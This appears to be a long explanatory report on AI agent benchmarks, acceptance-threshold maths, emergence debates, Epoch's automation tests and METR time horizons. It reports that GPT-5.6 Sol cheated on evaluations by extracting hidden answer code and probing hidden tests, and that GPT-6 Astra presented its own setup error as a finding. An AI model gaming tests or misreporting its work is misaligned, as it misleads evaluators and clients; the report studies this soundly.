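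Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a later version of the test, which has only 122 public tasks. The table shows both metrics for each version. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's mean score. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the test's organizers reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the first version.

| Model | Pass rate, v1 | Mean score, v1 | Pass rate, v1.1 | Mean score, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
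| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 46.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The same GPT-6 Astra model has a pass rate 8.4 points higher and a mean score 13.8 points higher on the new version than on the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score is about five points lower on the new version, even though it ran at a higher reasoning effort. No single correction would make scores from the two versions comparable, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% can't extend the series that began at 24.0%.

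Scores for one model can also change within a version. OpenAI reported a mean score of 40.5% for Fable 5 in July and 48.7% in September. The September table uses the best result at any reasoning effort, which may explain the difference.

The two metrics are easy to mix up. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, an independent tracker, ranks two figures from Google DeepMind in one column, a mean score of 75.8% and a pass rate of 39.5%. The metrics also differ on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where Clark reports that Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit.

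Agents' Last Exam also gives some idea of how much a scaffold can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool. Across well-built systems, though, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. This is indirect evidence that better models account for a good part of the progress on the Remote Labor Index. It is indirect because every agent had the same five-hour limit, so the comparison did not test the effect of raising the limit from one hour to 24.

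### Why one model can score 6%, 24% and 85%

GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, passed 24.0% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. These results are for the same model, so the differences must come from the tests and the conditions it ran under. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects on the index, which is likewise compatible with rates above 70% on GDPval.

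Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of work. GDPval's tasks largely involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which current models do well, whereas most of the index's projects are visual or audio work. Even the weak agents of 2025 had some success on the index with report writing and code for interactive charts. Project length seems to matter less than one might expect, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on index projects that took humans longer.

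The models' relative positions also change between tests. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the index, but it had no lead on Agents' Last Exam. If the tests measured a single ability and differed only in difficulty, a lead that large should have appeared on both.

The standards also differ. A deliverable wins on GDPval if it is better than the one it's compared with, whereas on the index one serious fault can be enough to get a project rejected. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture might have won a comparison of pictures, but the client had also ordered a floor plan and furniture layouts, and the picture didn't come from a usable 3D model.

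Which figure to use therefore depends on the decision. A manager who wants a first draft of a report can learn more from GDPval, while a company that hopes to stop hiring freelance animators should look at the index. Neither figure estimates how much white-collar work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues point out that even an agent that scored 100% on the index might do worse than people at tutoring or managing a project, because the index excludes work that requires dealing with a client or belonging to a team.

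## Why steady quality gains can produce sudden jumps in usable work

The share of AI work that clients accept can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even if the work improves at a steady pace. Clients accept a deliverable only if it meets their standard, so an improvement that leaves it below that standard doesn't change their decision. Two simple mathematical models show roughly how large this effect can be. They also help interpret the Remote Labor Index, on which the Center for AI Safety reported that the top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

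### The threshold model

Suppose a single number could measure the quality of a deliverable, and the quality of an agent's deliverables follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation, or spread for short, measures how much quality varies from one deliverable to the next. If clients accept everything above a bar b, the share they accept is

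A = Φ((m − b)/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, defines a pass rate in the same way, as the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds a threshold. The result depends only on the distance between the mean and the bar, counted in spreads. If the average deliverable is exactly at the bar, clients accept half.

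Now suppose the first generation of an agent averages two spreads below the bar, and each later generation raises the mean by 0.4 spreads.

| Generation | Mean, in spreads from the bar | Accepted share | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.3% | – |
| 2 | −1.6 | 5.5% | 3.2 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 11.5% | 6.0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 21.2% | 9.7 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 34.5% | 13.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 15.5 |
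| 7 | +0.4 | 65.5% | 15.5 |
| 8 | +0.8 | 78.8% | 13.3 |
| 9 | +1.2 | 88.5% | 9.7 |

Quality improves by the same amount with each generation, but the sixth generation adds almost five times as many percentage points to the acceptance rate as the second. When mean quality is near the bar, many deliverables only just fail, so a small improvement lifts a lot of them over it. Few deliverables are that close when the mean is far below the bar. Once the mean passes the bar, the gains shrink again because clients already accept most of the work.

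A forecast based on only the first two generations could be too low or too high. A straight line through them predicts 18% for the sixth generation, but the actual share is 50%. Assuming the share keeps growing by the same factor gives 184%, which is impossible.

On the Remote Labor Index, a score of 2.5% puts the average deliverable 1.96 spreads below the bar, and a score of 15.8% puts it 1.00 below. The sixfold rise therefore reflects an improvement of about one spread, or between two and three generations in the table. Because the scores represent only six and 38 successful projects, the improvement could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.3 spreads. A further 0.96 spreads would raise the score to about 48%, but the changes in test conditions between the two scores can't all be repeated.

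The calculation also can't show whether the mean, the bar or the spread changed, because a score determines only the ratio (m − b)/s. That ratio goes from −2 to −1 if the mean rises by one spread, if the bar falls by one spread, or if the spread doubles with the mean unchanged. In the last case, the agent would be more erratic and no better on average.

The same arithmetic explains part of the slowdown on GDPval, where the bar is a professional's deliverable. Measured in spreads, the monthly gain in OpenAI's win-or-tie rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.14 to 0.05 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is a milder slowdown than in percentage points, but it is still large, so the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation.

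### How the spread and the bar change the result

More variation in quality raises the acceptance rate of an agent whose work is usually below the bar and lowers it for one whose work is usually above. If an agent averages one unit of quality below the bar and its spread is also one unit, clients accept 16% of its work. If the spread is half a unit, they accept only 2.3%, because fewer deliverables are far enough above the agent's average to reach the bar. For an agent that averages one unit above the bar, the same reduction in spread raises acceptance from 84% to 98%. Making a weak agent more consistent could therefore lower its score on the Remote Labor Index.

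A smaller spread also makes the rise more sudden. Raising acceptance from 2.3% to 97.7% takes a quality improvement of four times the spread. If each generation adds 0.4 units of quality, that takes ten generations when the spread is one unit, but only two when it is 0.2. With no spread, acceptance jumps from zero to 100% in one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example of this last case, in which a score rises smoothly as the AI model gets larger and the pass rate jumps when the score crosses the threshold.

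This is why agents' success rate can jump suddenly on a single task but rise gradually across an occupation. One company's monthly sales charts are much alike, so agents might go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a generation or two. An occupation's assignments vary far more in difficulty, so the jump could come years earlier for the easy ones than for the hard ones.

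If quality varies between attempts at the same assignment, repeating the work raises the chance of getting an acceptable deliverable. If each attempt has an independent 16% chance of success, eight attempts will produce at least one acceptable deliverable 75% of the time, but someone has to review them to find it.

The bar can also move. If it rises by 0.2 spreads per generation, half as fast as the mean, the first six accepted shares become 2.3%, 3.6%, 5.5%, 8.1%, 11.5% and 15.9%. The sixth generation gets about a third as much work accepted as it would with a fixed bar. Clients may well raise their standards once polished drafts are cheap and common, but they may also accept lower standards for a lower price. The Danish maker of bicycle lights might accept a rougher forecast for an internal discussion than for its bank. If an agent's mean is one spread below the bar, lowering the bar by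 half a spread raises the accepted share from 16% to 31%.

The Remote Labor Index's standard for acceptable work stays fairly steady because the freelancers' deliverables that set it don't change. How high the standard is also depends on the graders, and Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what keeps graders from judging by superficial features. Because the standard matters so much, MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed acceptance at three levels of quality.

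### When every requirement has to be met

A single quality score is a poor description of work that one mistake can ruin. Sehwag, one of the Remote Labor Index researchers, gave the example of an attractive window design in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*: "if the dimensions are incorrect, it doesn't matter how pleasing it looks." A second model suits such work better. Suppose a deliverable has n requirements, the agent meets each one with probability p, and the client accepts only if it meets them all. If failures are independent of one another, the accepted share is

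A = pⁿ

With 20 requirements, an agent that meets each one 95% of the time gets 36% of its work accepted. At 99%, it gets 82%.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 20 requirements | 50 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The first column is also the average rubric score. Between the last two rows, that score rises by only four points, from 95% to 99%, while acceptance of a deliverable with 50 requirements rises by more than 50 points. Those four points could take a lot of work to gain, because the failure rate has to fall to a fifth of its previous level, from one requirement in 20 to one in 100. If an agent starts by failing 20% of requirements and halves its failure rate with each generation, the accepted share of work with 20 requirements goes from 1% to 12%,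 36%, 60% and 78%.

Real clients forgive some mistakes, which greatly increases the share of work they accept. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time. A client who tolerates one failure would accept 74% of the agent's work, about double the share that a client who tolerates none would accept.

The assumption that failures are independent matters even more. In the market report, for example, both failed rubric items came from a badly built spreadsheet, and an agent that builds one bad spreadsheet may fail several related items at once. When failures cluster like this, more of the other deliverables have none. If four deliverables in five are flawless and the rest meet each requirement only 75% of the time, the average rubric score is still 95%, but the client accepts 80% of the work instead of 36%. At the other extreme, if every deliverable contained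 exactly one mistake, the average would still be 95%, but a strict client would accept nothing.

An average rubric score of 95% on 20 requirements is therefore compatible with any acceptance rate from zero to 95%. Acceptance also rises more smoothly when failures cluster in the same pieces of work. If every piece that failed one requirement failed them all, acceptance would equal the rubric score and rise with it from 95% to 99%.

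Results from two of the tests suggest that real failures cluster in particular tasks. The best model in the first round of APEX-Agents had a rubric score of 39.5%. If its failures were independent, it would pass only about 2.4% of tasks with four criteria, the typical number, but it passed 24.0% of all tasks. Tasks with only one or two criteria account for some of the difference, but the expected rate would be just 16% even if every task had two. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 12.4 points on the mean score and by 10.2 points on the pass rate, so requiring full credit did not make the improvement look more sudden.

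### Do the jumps come from the metric?

The formula pⁿ is also central to a debate about whether AI abilities in general arrive suddenly. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and that appeared abruptly in larger ones, at sizes nobody had predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

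Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as models get larger. If a sum counts as correct only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power L. For long answers, this score stays near zero and then rises sharply as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent, but the formula reproduced the general shape of the reported jumps.

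"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make steady gains look sudden, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When whole answers were scored as right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. Counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right showed steady improvement in the same outputs. On a larger set of test questions, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, got some of them right.

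Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The team also created a jump deliberately. They took simple networks that reconstruct images, whose error fell smoothly as the networks grew, and counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly, as in the threshold model.

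The finding about small test sets also matters for the Remote Labor Index. An agent three spreads below the bar would complete 0.13% of projects, so in a set of 240 it would most likely complete none. Agents could therefore improve from five spreads below the bar to three without any change in their scores on the index.

Later work found jumps that a smoother metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy began to improve only after a model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, showed the same turning point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters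 of good and bad performers, again on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the statistic used in the BIG-Bench analysis. That statistic doesn't count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% across four models as emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

These results make it unlikely that every jump comes from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every jump does, and they say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities.

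A different reply is that, for paid work, the jump is real even though the metric causes it. A client who needs a window that fits either can or can't use the design, and payment depends on whether they can. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point about abilities in general, that whether a jump is a mirage depends partly on what the metric means for mastery of the task, and not only on its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind.

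The two positions are compatible, because a continuous measure is better for predicting progress, while the yes-or-no measure is better for deciding whether a company can do without a person on the task. The continuous measure registers improvement before clients start accepting more of the work. The sudden jump applies when AI completes a task end to end, and much less when it assists a person, so AI's economic value grows more smoothly than the acceptance rate suggests.

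### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how much of its own staff's work AI can do and how far the results fall short of being usable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems some of his tasks and counted one as completed only if he would want to use the product in practice. The systems failed all of them. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack and to Epoch's website. The agent transferred part of the text to Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Ho put the chance that an AI could do the whole job at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

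Epoch expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, with first results in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the set-up. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centers
- research design

Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Unlike on GDPval, it had to gather relevant material itself.

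In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' work with rubrics based on what Epoch would look for in an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. The researchers still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

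Meeting 65% of rubric items does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the items they met may have been the easier ones. For instance, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Even if the items were equally hard, a model that met each of ten independent items 65% of the time would meet all ten in only 1.3% of its deliverables.

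Some of the faults were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, included so much information that it obscured the message, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple chart. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with those tasks.

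Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 already produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models improve, and they expect the economic effect to grow as more tasks reach that standard. If Epoch had kept the chart task as a twelfth task and the leaders had received a full score on it, their average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks that Epoch could hand over would have gone from zero to one.

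The removal also makes the October result look a little worse than it is. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the models will always fail every task that remains. A trend in the number of automated tasks would have to include the removed tasks. Eleven tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. An agent that met the standard on 15.8% of such tasks, Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, would still fail all 11 about 15% of the time.

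Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November, although they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These results fit the threshold model, in which an AI can improve a great deal while its work stays below the required standard.

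## Task time horizons and their doubling times

Time horizons are measured on tasks that take humans from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Even weak models complete a few of these tasks, so the measure can track progress that a test of only hard projects would mostly miss until agents began to finish some of them. The length of software task that the best models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the newest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any recent model, because the strongest models now solve many of the longest tasks.

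### How to estimate a horizon

The estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge whether a client would like it.

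METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

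Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

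For 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, which gives

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours, and the 80% horizon is about 52 minutes. The same agent still has a 24% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so an agent can complete some tasks that are much longer than its horizon.

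An employer might care more about the 80% horizon, but it is the less reliable of the two. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations that an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on easy tasks. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

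### What a two-hour horizon means

An agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes than the humans whose times set the horizon. Those humans are professionals who start without any knowledge of the project, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than experienced employees. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they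 had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The same reasoning would apply to checking a thousand invoices. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand.

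### From seven months to under four

The seven-month doubling time comes from the first results, published in March 2025. In January 2026, METR released a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time for three starting dates.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
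|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The starting date affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. On one set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is a little over half of the doubling time since 2019, and on the other it is less than half. Progress may have sped up, but the shorter periods contain fewer models, so each model affects the estimate more. The confidence interval for the 130.8-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, equivalent to the time horizon growing by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 a year.

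Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 comes from lower horizon estimates for old models. The revision cut the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. Together, these changes add about 0.8 doublings to the growth between the two models, with four-fifths of that coming from GPT-4's lower estimate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so a steeper trend can reflect the choice of tasks as well as the speed of progress.

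The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

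The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. It falls within the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so it doesn't by itself show that progress has accelerated since January. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is close to the revised figure for models since 2023. Comparing 3.6 months with seven suggests that the pace has nearly doubled, but much of that difference comes from fitting the trend from a later start date.

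### Current horizons

The table shows the 50% horizons of selected models. The first five come from the January 2026 revision.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
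| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counts cheating as failure, and METR (2026) does not consider it robust. The GPT-6 Astra figure, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is based on the longer tasks in the November update. "A work week" is a rough description of that figure, and because the tasks changed, the increase from 12 hours to about 40 is a poor basis for calculating a growth rate.

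Even with these uncertainties, progress in 2026 was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, half the central forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

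### Why the intervals became so wide

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need tasks on both sides of that point. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence about the upper limit of what it could do. The interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 130.8 days, that is almost 16 months of progress.

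Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when a time-horizon test's tasks become too easy, its estimates get longer and their intervals get wider, instead of scores bunching near 100%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

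Small analytical choices also matter more at this end of the scale. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its use of regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme estimates. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This probably explains why the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from the 14.5 hours that Becker remembered to about 12. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so those for the more recent models are probably a little high.

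Data on how long tasks take humans is weakest for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about 29% of all 228 tasks lack a usable measurement.

Getting more measurements would be expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. METR usually collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the total to $32,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. If METR relies on estimates of task length instead, it can include longer tasks, but a horizon of several weeks will then depend on guesses.

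### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much one scoring decision can change a time horizon. METR found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also planted code in preliminary submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
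|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually uses the first option. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. The first and last rows differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

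Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for judging whether an AI system can do a job, because a client who orders a program that sorts invoices can't use one that only looks up the answers to the acceptance test. But this rule may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not existed. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure depends partly on how the evaluators phrased the tasks.

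METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of competing models. Using the trend to fill a gap in the evidence is reasonable when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but the resulting conclusion can't serve as independent evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

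### Does twice as long mean equally harder?

The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a monotone spline, a curve f(log₂ t) that never falls but can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others.

They also fitted a version based on item-response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. In this version, each task has its own difficulty θ, and

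log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

A task's difficulty θ is f(log₂ t) plus one adjustment for the group of similar tasks it belongs to and another for the task itself. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can therefore differ in how hard they are for AI.

The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the task groups and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions scored better on average than the straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy.

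Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so current horizons change little. The reanalysis also offers some support for the published trend. After rescaling, METR's horizons match the item-response estimates of ability almost perfectly, and more closely than they match the corrected horizons. The plot therefore tracks growth in ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

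The finding is more troubling for longer tasks. The flat stretch shows that the relationship between human time and difficulty can change, and nobody knows what that relationship is beyond about 30 hours. Doubling a horizon from 40 hours to 80 could be much easier or much harder than earlier doublings, so a date based on extending the trend that far could be too late or too early.

### Errors in the human times

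METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although that figure often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in November with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves varied much more.

Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the other sources of error.

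The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because it doesn't change if every recorded time is off by the same factor. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is also halved. On a logarithmic scale, all the points move down by the same distance, so the slope of the line stays the same.

An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and the available data can't rule this out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but gradually become too short, until a task recorded at 16 hours would really take an average professional 32. There would then be 10.9 doublings between the two tasks instead of 9.9, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one.

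### Work that needs judgment

All of these horizons come from tasks that a program can score. For the November update, METR also tested models on AI research tasks whose success is partly a matter of judgment. Models did worse on these tasks than on coding.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness in its own data.

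One likely reason is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks were no surprise.

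The two tests are a small sample of work that needs judgment, and both concern research rather than fields such as law or marketing. The number of useful designs can also stay at zero while the designs improve. One round of results is not enough to tell whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level.

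## Whether longer paid tasks are harder for AI

Applying time horizons to paid work assumes that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and that its success falls at a similar rate in every field. Both assumptions hold reasonably well for software tasks with checkable answers. On other tasks, length usually has much less effect on success, and it has no visible effect on the Remote Labor Index.

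### What a forecaster has to assume

A forecaster can use a model's 50% horizon on software tasks to predict its success in market research only if success there also falls with task length and reaches 50% at about the same length. In that case, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would have about an even chance of producing the Danish company's market report, which takes an analyst 16 hours. To predict when the model could write longer reports, the forecaster also needs to know how steeply success falls with length, because that determines how much a given improvement lengthens the horizon.

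The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes humans twice as long. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on software and research tasks is about −0.6. A model that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. With a slope of −0.1, it would complete 48% and 45%, and task length would be a weak predictor of which tasks it could do.

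### No decline on the Remote Labor Index

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken freelancers and compared each model's success rate across the groups. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could not do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The center concluded that time horizons poorly describe performance on the index, although it accepts that longer tasks are harder in specific fields such as coding.

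The slope is uncertain because the models completed few projects, with Claude Fable 5 completing the most at 38. The center reports that the human times follow a log-normal distribution, and they vary widely, with a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 29 in the index. With that much variation, the margin of error on Fable 5's slope is about ±0.18. A flat result therefore rules out a slope as steep as −0.6, but not a gentle decline of around −0.1.

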